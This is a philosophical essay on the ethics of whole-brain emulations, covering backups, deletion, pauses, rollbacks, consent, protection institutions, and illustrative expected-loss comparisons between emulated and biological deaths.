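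Bradley and Saad accuse OpenMind of ten kinds of wrong, including deception, exploitation and wrongful destruction. They accept that a person might survive having her memory erased. But OpenMind also routinely deletes entire copies, and they think common-sense morality counts destroying a person as a serious wrong unless there is a special excuse. On their view, OpenMind has destroyed a great many people, and keeping one Emma running doesn't make up for destroying the others.

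The obvious excuse is self-defence, since an unsafe Emma might cause a catastrophe. Bradley and Saad give three reasons for rejecting it:

- OpenMind destroyed many Emmas while they were too confused to threaten anybody.
- Even the competent Emmas posed no immediate and significant threat. Deleting them was like assassinating innocent scientists because somebody might misuse their abilities.
- If Emma is more dangerous than an ordinary person, that is because OpenMind created her, knowing the risk.

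The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the earliest Emmas may have been too confused to be people. The third reason isn't decisive either, because although members of the public had no part in creating Emma, OpenMind could surely stop her on their behalf if she were about to kill them.

The second reason is much stronger, especially because Emma is software. Self-defence excuses killing only when nothing milder would work, and OpenMind can always pause a dangerous copy and store her. A stored copy can't attack anyone, so deleting her afterwards frees disk space but protects nobody.

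Bradley and Saad doubt that backups would solve the problem. They worry that backups would reduce wrongful destruction only by multiplying wrongful creation. That seems right if OpenMind runs the backups through the same tests, but storing a file creates nobody new. They also worry that OpenMind would need some plan to stop people from eventually destroying the backups, and this worry is harder to answer.

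OpenMind might instead promise Emma a few happy years to make up for everything. Bradley and Saad quote Schwitzgebel's reply that punching a colleague in the nose wrongs her even if you have helped her get a large pay rise. Happy years for the final Emma also wouldn't benefit the Emmas OpenMind deleted.

### A backup that nobody needed

In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel imagines that a Dr. Evil deletes Shriya's backup, but she never needs it and nobody notices. He is sure that Dr. Evil has wronged her by putting her at risk, but he is less sure how badly. He asks whether the wrong is similar to assault and how it differs from ordinary reckless endangerment.

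It is more like reckless endangerment than assault. In English law, assault means making someone expect immediate violence, and Shriya expects nothing. In Pennsylvania, a person commits reckless endangerment by recklessly doing something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury", according to the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Recklessly endangering another person*. The victim needn't be injured.

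Dr. Evil is worse than reckless because he deletes the backup on purpose, though this doesn't make parachuting any more likely to go wrong. It is like secretly taking the reserve parachute out of Shriya's pack before a jump on which the main one opens. Nobody would call that harmless, even though she lands safely.

It is hard to say what Shriya lost. When Marta's operator erased her unused copy, Marta lost about 0.4 units on average, but that average includes futures in which she needed the copy. In the future that actually happens, Shriya lives exactly as she would have otherwise. Dr. Evil did frustrate her wish not to be in danger, but people mostly have that wish because they don't want to get hurt, and she wasn't hurt.

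Perhaps she lost an option. She thought she could jump and still come home if her parachute failed, and she might have stayed on the ground had she known she had no backup. This explains part of what is wrong with deceiving her, but it doesn't explain why gambling with a baby's life is just as wrong, since a baby makes no such choices.

Counting the risk itself as a harm also gives odd results. Suppose one jumper faces a 50% risk of breaking her leg, a harm of 100 units, and another faces a 25% risk of the same injury. If the risks count as harms of 50 and 25 units and both women break their legs, the first has lost 150 units and the second 125, although their injuries are identical. It is simpler to say that Shriya lost nothing but Dr. Evil still wronged her, because he had no right to leave her life to luck.

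Schwitzgebel also asks whether it matters if the restored Shriya would be the same person, and it probably does. If she would be the same person, Dr. Evil took away Shriya's protection against death. If she would be only a successor, a crash would have killed Shriya with or without the backup. The backup would then be more like a letter for Alaleh to open after the funeral, and destroying it would still wrong Shriya without endangering her.

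If a careless clerk had erased the backup instead, Shriya would probably have trouble suing him for the risk he created. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2023) explains that negligence law requires proof of actual damage, so exposing someone to a risk isn't enough, even if the risk was foreseeable and unreasonable. The paper challenges this rule, and archives of emulated minds would be a good example for its argument. A company could neglect thousands of backups and be liable only to the few people who turned out to need them, and those people could not sue because they would no longer exist.

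### Whether every wrong needs a harm

Some people think that nobody can wrong Shriya without making her life worse. Bradley and Saad mention a crude version of utilitarianism on which OpenMind does not wrong Emma as long as it gives her at least as much happiness as suffering. They think cases like Emma's show how implausible this view is.

A more careful utilitarian can still condemn Dr. Evil for taking a serious risk for no good reason, since we should judge his decision by what he could expect to happen rather than by how things turned out. But on this view his only wrong was taking that risk, and Shriya has no more reason to resent it than a stranger does.

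The two sides disagree most clearly about a pause that is safe, secret and useful. Suppose an operator pauses an emulated man for an hour every night to inspect his memories for faults, without telling him. The man never misses out on anything, and there is no real danger. If an act is wrong only when it causes or risks harm, the operator has done nothing wrong. Finding out might upset the man, which would be a harm, but his anger can't be what makes the pauses wrong, because it would make sense only if the operator had already wronged him.

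### Consent before a pause or a rollback

If the neighbour had asked for the sedative, the doctor wouldn't have wronged him by giving it. An emulated man can likewise agree to a pause, and the man who wakes will remember agreeing. Rolling a mind back to an earlier state is more complicated. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) reports that AI agents proposed rules about consent in 35 of 40 sessions. Some of these rules would require an agent's consent before anybody rolled it back, split it or ended it. Human rules about consent assume that the person who agrees will still exist afterwards, but none of the agents' rules addressed whether consent to a rollback binds whoever exists after it.

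Suppose an emulated woman agrees on Friday to be restored to her state from Monday, and then to work for a month without pay. She can consent to the restoration, whether it amounts to amnesia or death, because the days she is giving up are hers. But the unpaid month falls on a woman who doesn't remember agreeing to it. She may be the same person, who has forgotten her own promise, or a different person, whose time wasn't the first woman's to give away. In either case, the operator should tell her about the agreement and ask for her consent again.

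Now suppose that she agrees on Monday to a rollback at the end of the week, but by Friday she has fallen in love and refuses. She remembers agreeing, but she can still withdraw her consent, as a patient can after signing a consent form for surgery. The same seems true of a copy who agrees at noon to be ended at two o'clock and changes her mind an hour later. Even if the operator would never have started her without the agreement, that might entitle him to some of his money back, but it hardly entitles him to end her life. If she still doesn't mind at two o'clock, and nobody has pressured her, her consent is a good reason to think that ending her doesn't wrong her, even if she loses more than she realizes.

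People may also need to consent to being restarted. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that digital people might need a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that objected to being reloaded. For example, a worker might find her job unbearable and delete herself on Friday, and her employer might then reload her from a copy saved on Monday, before she had objected to anything. A ban that covered only the copy that objected would not prevent this. But a ban that covered all her earlier states would let her Friday self deny her Monday self any further life. A reasonable compromise would let someone restore her but not return her to that job.

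### When somebody engineered the wish

Companies could avoid refusals by making emulations that want to end. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft invented by Schwitzgebel and Garza. Its designers give it a deep desire to dive into the sun and send back scientific data, and it takes immense pleasure in doing so. It knows they designed it this way and approves. Bradley and Saad also discuss Steve Petersen's imaginary "Person-o-matic", a machine that makes people to order. Petersen argues that we could permissibly use it to make people who want above all to serve us.

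We can't dismiss Sun Probe's wish just because somebody else caused it, since nobody chooses their genes or upbringing. But Bradley and Saad think its consent is a poor model for Emma's. Sun Probe has its values from the start, whereas OpenMind has to train Emma to have hers. She can't consent beforehand to the process that makes her consent, and her consent can't be informed while OpenMind is deceiving her. OpenMind also gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on her values, so she is unlikely to discover that she disagrees with them.

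Unlike Sun Probe, an emulation of a particular person starts with wishes that no company designed. If a scanned woman was never much afraid of death, her calm about ending is her own. If she is terrified of being paused and asks a doctor to remove the fear, her later agreement to a pause should count too, because she chose the change while still afraid. But if her employer secretly removes the fear so that she will stop refusing, her agreement counts for very little. One test has three conditions, none of which Emma meets: the person agreed to the change beforehand, knew its purpose, and can still change her mind afterwards.

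### Competing to protect emulations

Individual good conduct may not be enough to protect someone as vulnerable as an emulation. To show why, Chomanski imagines a genie who offers a man named Balthasar the chance to give a frozen embryo a decent human life. But the child will carry an implant that lets Balthasar change its personality or kill it by pressing a button. Chomanski thinks it would be permissible for Balthasar to accept in a world where everyone always acts justly, but not in a world of sadists. In our world, it depends on whether institutions give people like Balthasar good reasons not to abuse their power.

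Philosophers in the republican tradition, who define freedom as not living at another person's mercy, might object even in the just world, because a slave with a kind owner is still not free. But they too would want institutions to limit the owner's power.

Chomanski doubts that a single central authority would do this well. Interest groups could influence who gets a licence to create emulations. Several studies have found that mandatory reporting and investigations by child protection services had no effect on children's wellbeing, and there is little solid evidence that ethics boards protect medical research participants. Sandberg has proposed that emulations should own their hardware or have legal protection for it, perhaps with encryption to keep intruders out. Chomanski replies that the people enforcing these protections would be no more trustworthy than the people they were meant to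 restrain.

That reply is slightly overstated, because even a judge of ordinary morals can treat an emulation better than an owner who profits from her work, if the judge gains nothing from it.

Chomanski would rather let emulations choose their protectors. They could earn money and pay private agencies to keep them safe, and a badly treated emulation could switch to another agency. Rival agencies would have a financial reason to look for abuse, because every victim would be a potential customer. Emulations might also choose their citizenship, so governments would compete for their taxes. He presents this as a rough sketch. Contracts wouldn't protect emulated animals, which can't sign them, so he suggests letting people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. He admits that governments might instead compete to attract laboratories by weakening their definitions of abuse.

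Competition would also do little for emulations who can't pay. Bradley and Saad warn that if employers can copy workers cheaply, wages may fall to the cost of running a worker, which would leave nothing for protection.

A paused emulation also can't complain, earn money or change agencies. Chomanski notes that if people survive scanning, they could hire an agency beforehand, and the contract could require it to check on them during any pause. But an operator could also roll an unhappy customer back to the day before she decided to leave, and she would never know she had wanted to. To catch this, a rival agency would need its own record of what she had said, on a computer the operator couldn't access.

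## Comparing the deaths of biological and emulated people

An operator who secretly rolls an emulated customer back by one day may do her very little harm, even though he wrongs her. A fatal heart attack can take half of a forty-year-old's life without anyone having wronged her. We need to compare how bad these endings are for the people who go through them by looking at what each one destroys and whether anyone can restore it.

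### Six endings side by side

The table compares six endings on the five features of death. "Reversible" means the feature is present but somebody can undo it. Ordinary biological death is the standard of comparison, so it counts as complete in every column, although some people die without pain. The entries in the other rows apply if the patient has an anaesthetic before the scan and the emulations stop instantly and without warning.

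| Ending | Suffering while dying | End of experience | Destruction of the body | Loss or change of identity | End of existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary biological death | Complete | Complete | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| Destructive scan, after which the emulation runs | Absent | Reversible or complete | Complete | Absent, or partial if the scan has errors | Absent or complete |
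| Pause, after which the emulation resumes | Absent | Reversible | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Restoration from a five-month-old backup | Absent | Reversible or complete | Reversible | Partial | Absent or complete |
| Deletion of one diverged copy | Absent | Complete | Complete | Partial | Complete |
| Deletion of the last copy | Absent | Complete | Complete | Complete | Complete |

Some cells for the scan and the restoration have two answers because philosophers disagree about whether the person who wakes up is the original or someone new. "Complete" applies if it is someone new. The identity column covers only memories, character and attachments, so its entry for a perfect scan is "absent" even if the person who wakes up is someone new with the patient's memories.

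Counting the cells marked "complete" would be a bad way to rank the endings. If a pause is never ended, only one cell in its row changes, from reversible to complete, yet the emulation loses as much good life as it would if it were deleted. A destructive scan destroys the patient's whole body, but that may be no loss to her if she wakes in a computer and likes her life there.

On the deprivation account, most of the harm comes from the end of experience, and how bad that is depends on whether the same person gets her experience back. The pause is therefore the least harmful of the six cases, if someone ends it. Deleting the last copy is as bad as the ordinary death of someone with the same future ahead of her. The scan and the restoration could be among the least or the most harmful cases, depending on whether the person who wakes up is the same person.

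### Adding doubt about who wakes up

Suppose Shriya has 40 good years ahead of her when her parachute fails, and somebody restores her from a five-month-old backup. If she has survived, she loses 2 units, the invented figure for her weakened connection to the future. If the woman who comes home is someone else, she loses all 40. If there is a 0.3 chance that restoration is really death, her expected loss is

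**0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 2 = 13.4 units.**

Shriya's expected loss is about a third of what a human with the same prospects loses by dying. The numbers are illustrative, but most of her loss comes from the doubt, which contributes 12 units, while the lost months contribute only 1.4. If the chance of death were only 5%, the doubt would still matter about as much as the lost months. Even if she had made a backup a minute before she jumped, her expected loss would still be 12 units.

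Philosophers have debated whether we can weigh such doubts this way when it comes to uploading. Agar's *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011) presents the choice as a bet. A healthy person who refuses to upload keeps her life, along with any enhancements that a biological brain can take. If she uploads, she either lives longer with a far more powerful mind or dies. Agar thinks that even someone who is 80% confident of surviving should refuse. His own doubt is about whether computers can think, and he calls the argument Searle's Wager after John Searle, who denies that they can. But someone who is sure that emulations think could still face the same bet if she doubts that the emulation would be her.

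Agar models his argument on Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to try to believe in God, however unlikely God's existence is. Agar recognizes that nothing in his wager is infinite, so the size of the risk matters. His book had suggested that it didn't, and Levy, in *Searle's wager*, objects that a rule against doing anything that might lead to death can't guide anybody, because too many actions might. Levy also thinks uploading is less likely to be death than Agar supposes.

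The blog post *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014) describes Agar's reply in the exchange. He concedes the point about small risks but argues that this risk is not small, because well-informed people disagree about it and any of us might be wrong. He imagines an omniscient being who offers you a bet on your main philosophical beliefs. You win a little money if they are true and die if they are false. Agar would not take this bet on his belief that everything is physical, though he is fairly sure of it.

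The post seems right to object that this example only restates the wager. Much of the example's force also comes from the size of the prize, since hardly anyone would risk death for a little money. Suppose a woman with 40 good biological years left faces Agar's 20% risk. Judged by the expected number of good years, uploading is worth it for her if it gives her more than 50 when it succeeds, because 0.8 × 50 = 40. Agar therefore also has to argue that the extra years are worth less than they seem.

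He makes an exception for people who are terminally ill, who have little or nothing to lose. Shriya also has little or nothing to lose once she has hit the ground, so her doubts are no reason not to restore her. They matter earlier, when she is deciding whether to jump.

Philosophical doubt about whether people survive being restored from backups is difficult to treat like an ordinary risk. If a thousand people jump with parachutes that fail three times in ten, about 300 of them will die. But if archives restore a thousand people from similar backups, probably either all of them have survived or none has. If the chance that none has is also three in ten, the average loss is the same, but a government might reasonably be more cautious about a policy that could turn out to have killed everybody.

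Very small doubts also lead to strange results. Suppose you think there is a one in a thousand chance that a person ends whenever she falls asleep and someone new wakes in the morning. If you had 40 good years ahead, you would appear to lose an average of 15 days every time you went to sleep. Nobody worries about this, partly because sleep is unavoidable. The calculation is more useful when the doubt is serious and there is a real alternative, such as not skydiving.

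The 0.3 should be the chance that Shriya doesn't survive and that this matters as much as it does in an ordinary death. If Derek Parfit is right, the restored Shriya could be a different person without this being nearly as bad for the original as death. Someone convinced by Parfit could therefore use a much lower number.

It seems worse to act only on the most likely view and ignore the others, which would lead Shriya to count her loss as 2 units. A hunter who is 70% sure that the shape in the bushes is a deer shouldn't shoot, because it could be a person.

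### Emulations with more to lose

In the comparison so far, the emulation and the human would have had equally good futures if they had lived. Bradley and Saad think that if Emma, their imaginary emulation, were treated well, her death would plausibly be much worse for her than death is for a typical human. She might otherwise have lived indefinitely on a computer, or enjoyed more good things than a human can.

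Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe several ways in which a digital mind could gain more from its resources than we do, including by running faster. Computer clocks already run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of years in one calendar year. They think its gain from a longer life should be measured by the time it experiences. By that measure, if a fire destroys an emulated woman who would otherwise have run for another year at 400 times normal speed, she loses about 400 years.

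Another is pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, but can't gain nearly as much from a single meal. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. Engineers could design minds without this imbalance, and without the boredom that spoils our pleasures.

This applies less well to emulations, because a faithful copy of a human brain gets bored as humans do. Shulman and Bostrom themselves warn that radical changes to a human mind might destroy the person's identity. So an emulation's main advantage would be a longer life. If Hanson is right that emulated minds wear out after about a century, an emulation could have 400 good years only if someone found a cure for this kind of ageing.

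Suppose somebody does, and Shriya has 400 units ahead of her. The 5% discount for her weakened connection now comes to 20 units instead of 2, so her expected loss is

**0.3 × 400 + 0.7 × 20 = 134 units.**

This is more than three times the 40 units that a human without a backup loses in an ordinary death. With these figures, Shriya loses less than the human only if the chance that restoration is death is below about 5%.

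The figure of 400 may be too high. On the time-relative interest account, a person has less of a stake in years when she will be very different. If her connection to her future self fades by 1% a year, a 400-year future is worth as much to her now as about 97 years with no fading, and a 40-year future as much as about 33. A future ten times as long is then worth only about three times as much.

Agar gives a different reason, using an example about money. Most people would rather have a one in ten chance of winning $1 million than a one in a thousand chance of winning $100 million, though both are worth $100,000 on average, because the first million buys most of what they want. He thinks the same is true of longer lives and more powerful minds, where modest improvements would already satisfy most of our desires. He adds that a vastly enhanced mind might no longer care about what we care about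 now, such as our children.

That may be a good reason for a human not to gamble on becoming an emulation, but it is less convincing when applied to someone who already is one. Agar accepts that $1 million means little to a very rich person, and says that we can't adopt that person's point of view before we have the money. But an emulated woman who has planned her next 400 years already has the equivalent point of view, and being told that 40 years is enough for most people would probably not console her.

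How long Shriya could live also differs from how long she would have lived. Shulman and Bostrom expect that economic pressure will often lead to obsolete minds being erased and replaced with more productive ones. If Shriya's employer was going to erase her next month anyway, the deprivation account implies that she loses only a month of life if a fire destroys her today, just as someone about to die of cancer loses little by dying of a heart attack. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a mind that dies young when it could have lived for a very long time has an especially strong claim to be helped. They are surely right that an employer shouldn't be able to make killing his workers less serious by planning to do it soon.

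### Two couples in a fire

In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a fire sweeping through your neighbourhood. The firefighters can rescue either you and your spouse, two ordinary humans, or Shriya and her partner Alaleh, who have backups from seven months ago. He tentatively answers that they should probably save you and your spouse. He then asks about backups from ten years ago or from childhood.

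If you and your spouse each have 40 good years ahead, your deaths would be a combined loss of 80 units. The table gives the combined expected loss for Shriya and Alaleh, again assuming a 0.3 chance that restoration is death. The invented connection strengths for the two older backups are still 0.6 and 0.05, and the strength for the seven-month-old backup is 0.93.

| Age of both backups | Loss if each woman has 40 good years ahead | Loss if each woman has 400 good years ahead |
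|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 28 | 279 |
| Ten years | 46 | 464 |
| From childhood | 77 | 772 |

With equal futures, the firefighters should save the humans in every case, though it is almost a tie if the backups are from childhood. With the longer futures, they should save Shriya and Alaleh even if the backups are only seven months old.

The result in that last case depends on doubt about identity. If the firefighters were certain that restoration was survival, the two women would lose only 56 units between them, and the humans would come first. So the more people doubt that a restored backup is the same person, the more urgently they should want to rescue emulations. Somebody who says that the restored Shriya is "just a copy" can't also say that the fire matters little to the original because she has a backup.

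The figures also assume that the backups are stored safely and that somebody will buy the two women new bodies. If nobody will, the backups are no use to them. If the backups are from before they met, both women would survive as individuals but lose their marriage, because neither would remember the other. You and your spouse would also lose your marriage if you died in the fire, but neither of you would live on as a stranger to the other.

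Real firefighters don't estimate how many good years people have left, and most of us would be uneasy if they did. They try to reach whoever they can. If they can choose whom to save first, a simple rule such as "people without backups first" is easy to follow and gives reasonable results when everyone's prospects are similar. But it doesn't account for the possibility that someone might have a 400-year future, and the people it puts last may well want a justification.

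### Whether being irreplaceable is a privilege

The same rule would have larger effects in health care. Schwitzgebel asks whether governments should subsidize health care more heavily for ordinary humans than for AI persons whose maintenance costs just as much. He worries that if irreplaceable humans always come first, they will be privileged because nobody can restore them, and AI persons will not have fully equal rights.

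One reply draws on Bostrom and Shulman, who think that two beings with the same moral status can deserve different treatment if they have different interests at stake. For example, doctors might give a life-saving treatment to a younger patient instead of an older one because the younger one will benefit more, without thinking that the older one matters less. Similarly, a doctor could treat a human before an emulation with a backup because the human stands to lose 40 units and the emulation 13.4, even if the two have the same moral status.

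If a hospital says it treats humans first because emulated people have backups, we can test that reason by switching who has the backup. Suppose a fire has destroyed an emulated man's archive, while a human patient has had a harmless brain scan that technicians are ready to run if he dies. If the hospital prioritises patients by need, it should now treat the emulated man first. If it still treats the human first, it is favouring humans.

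The reply also limits the priority to life-saving treatment. A backup doesn't relieve the pain of an emulated woman whose damaged arm sensors hurt all day. If her pain is as bad as a human's and costs as much to treat, the fact that the human is irreplaceable is no reason to make her wait. Most medicine relieves pain or disability without saving a life, so the argument justifies a much smaller difference in spending than Schwitzgebel's question might suggest.

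But even a hospital that passed the test might treat emulations unfairly. Priority for the young evens out over a lifetime, because someone who loses by the rule at seventy could have benefited from it at twenty. Under a rule that gave priority to people without backups, an emulation with a backup would be at the back of the queue all her life, and if there were always enough humans waiting, she would never reach the front.

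The rule would also penalize people for being careful. Shriya pays for an expensive backup every year, and because of this the hospital gives her lower priority than people without one. She might reasonably stop making backups, much as people would hesitate to install smoke alarms if the fire brigade then came to their houses last.

A government could deal with both problems by paying for backups and new bodies. Schwitzgebel asks whether storage should be a public service for AI persons who can't afford it, and the figures suggest that it should. If Shriya's processors fail, a recent backup reduces her expected loss from 40 units to 13.4. That reduction of 26.6 units is about two-thirds of what a successful repair would achieve. If a backup costs much less than a repair, a health service with a limited budget should buy backups for everyone before funding repairs. An emulation who had to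 wait behind a human for repair would then at least have a backup.

Humans who claim priority because their need is greater must also accept losing it when others need more. A health service that counts good years of life would repair an emulation with 400 such years ahead before treating a human with 40. Emulations might also be far cheaper to keep alive. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. If so, the same energy would sustain 120 times as much digital life as human life. They think this is a powerful argument for favouring digital minds when energy is scarce, though taken far enough it would leave no money for human hospitals.

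An emulation with 400 units to lose is worse off without help than the human is. It therefore has the greater need even if need depends only on how badly off someone will be without help, not on how few resources it takes to help them. That distinction is fair, and it would deal with the energy example.

Shulman and Bostrom consider whether humans could openly claim a privilege instead. States already spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners, so perhaps a species may favour its own members. They advise caution, because people have used similar arguments to justify oppression, and they ask how this one would differ from a doctrine of racial supremacy. They also note that we may have closer ties to digital minds who work with us than to human strangers on the other side of the world. Differences between minds can sometimes justify different treatment, but they hardly do so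 for an emulation, whose mind is very similar to a human's.

They are more sympathetic to a guaranteed minimum for humans. They note that societies already protect groups that are expensive to support, such as elderly people, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. If digital minds made the world enormously rich, even 0.01% of its resources might be enough for humans to live very well. Such a guarantee seems easier to defend than a rule that always puts humans first, because it would protect humans without anybody having to pretend that their need is always greatest.

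### Dangerous work

A backup can make an emulated worker a better choice than a human for a dangerous job, but the human may be the better choice if the emulation has much longer to live. Suppose that a repair inside a damaged reactor carries a one in a thousand risk of death. A human with 40 good years ahead loses about 15 days on average. An emulated worker with the same future and a five-month-old backup loses about 4.5 days, assuming a 0.3 chance that being restored from the backup still counts as death. If she has 400 good years ahead, she loses about six weeks, and the human should go instead.

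An employer may also take more risks with someone he thinks he can replace. If he sends the emulated worker on missions with a one in ten chance of destruction, she loses about 1.34 units, or sixteen months, per mission on average, even if she has only 40 good years ahead. That is more than thirty times what the human loses on one of her safer missions. Making a new backup before each mission would reduce the loss only to about fourteen months, because nearly all of it comes from doubt about whether the restored worker would be the same person.

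Workers will disagree about how large that doubt is. One who thinks there is a 5% chance that restoration is death would expect to lose 3.9 units by being destroyed, while a colleague who puts the chance at 50% would expect to lose 21. They should be able to ask for very different wages, and to refuse the work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that we could require sentient digital minds to be able to turn down tasks for good reasons. A worker's belief that the job might kill her is surely a good reason, even if her employer disagrees with her about personal identity.

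Often the emulated worker doesn't need to enter the reactor, because she can send in a robot and lose only an afternoon's work if radiation destroys it. This is much safer than relying on a backup, and it avoids the question of whether a restored copy would be the same person. A human could also operate the robot from a control room, so in many cases neither of them needs to take the risk.

Armies have a stronger reason to treat emulated soldiers as replaceable. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a closely coordinated group of minds that didn't care about individual casualties might have an advantage in war, as long as the group could recover. An army with good backups could recover from almost any battle. But soldiers who began as scans of particular people would have ordinary human fears, and a general who thought they were easy to restore might start wars he would otherwise avoid.

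### Killing someone who has a backup

Schwitzgebel also asks whether killing the restored Shriya is murder, and whether it matters if her new backup is ten days or ten years old.

Human law already covers a similar case. If a man stabs his neighbour, meaning to kill her, and a surgeon saves her life, he is guilty of attempted murder, not murder, but in England he can still go to prison for life. A backup can save Shriya as the surgeon saved the neighbour, and it excuses her attacker just as little. If he didn't know she had a backup, he meant to end her life. If he knew and tried to erase it first, his intention is even clearer.

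An attacker who knows about the backup and leaves it alone has a better defence, because he can say that he never meant to kill anyone and only wanted Shriya to lose ten days. But if there is a 0.3 chance that restoration is death, he has risked her life without asking her. In 1946 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld the murder conviction of a teenager who had put one bullet in a revolver, held it against a friend's side and pulled the trigger three times, although he said he hadn't expected it to fire.

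In that case, nobody doubted that the friend was dead. Here, a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Shriya had died, while a woman who remembered being Shriya sat in the courtroom. A 30% chance of death falls far short of that standard. Philosophers can't settle whether she died, so lawmakers would do better to create a separate crime of destroying a running person without her consent. A court could then convict the attacker without first deciding that question.

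It is less clear whether the sentence should depend on the age of the backup. With 40 good years ahead, Shriya's expected loss is about 12 units if the backup is ten days old and 23 if it is ten years old. But courts don't treat the murder of an eighty-year-old as a minor offence just because she had little time left. Jeff McMahan thinks the harm of death varies a great deal, but he holds that killing one person is as wrong as killing another, because it fails to respect someone who deserves respect. On that view, the basic sentence should be the same for both backups. A judge could still add to it for the ten lost years, as judges do when an assault leaves lasting injuries.

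There may even be reasons to punish killing emulations more severely than killing biological people. Bostrom and Shulman note that an invader who massacres a human population also destroys the country's economic production, whereas one who hacks or replaces a digital population can leave the hardware intact and take over production. A single security flaw might also let an attacker kill millions of emulations at once. If killing emulations is easier and more profitable, deterring it may take a heavier penalty.

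Some killers may not fear any penalty. An emulated assassin could make a copy of himself, send it to destroy Shriya and have it delete itself afterwards. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that when minds will sacrifice themselves for a common goal, the law may have to target that goal or whoever created the minds. A court could still imprison the original assassin for planning the killing and make him pay Shriya for a new body.
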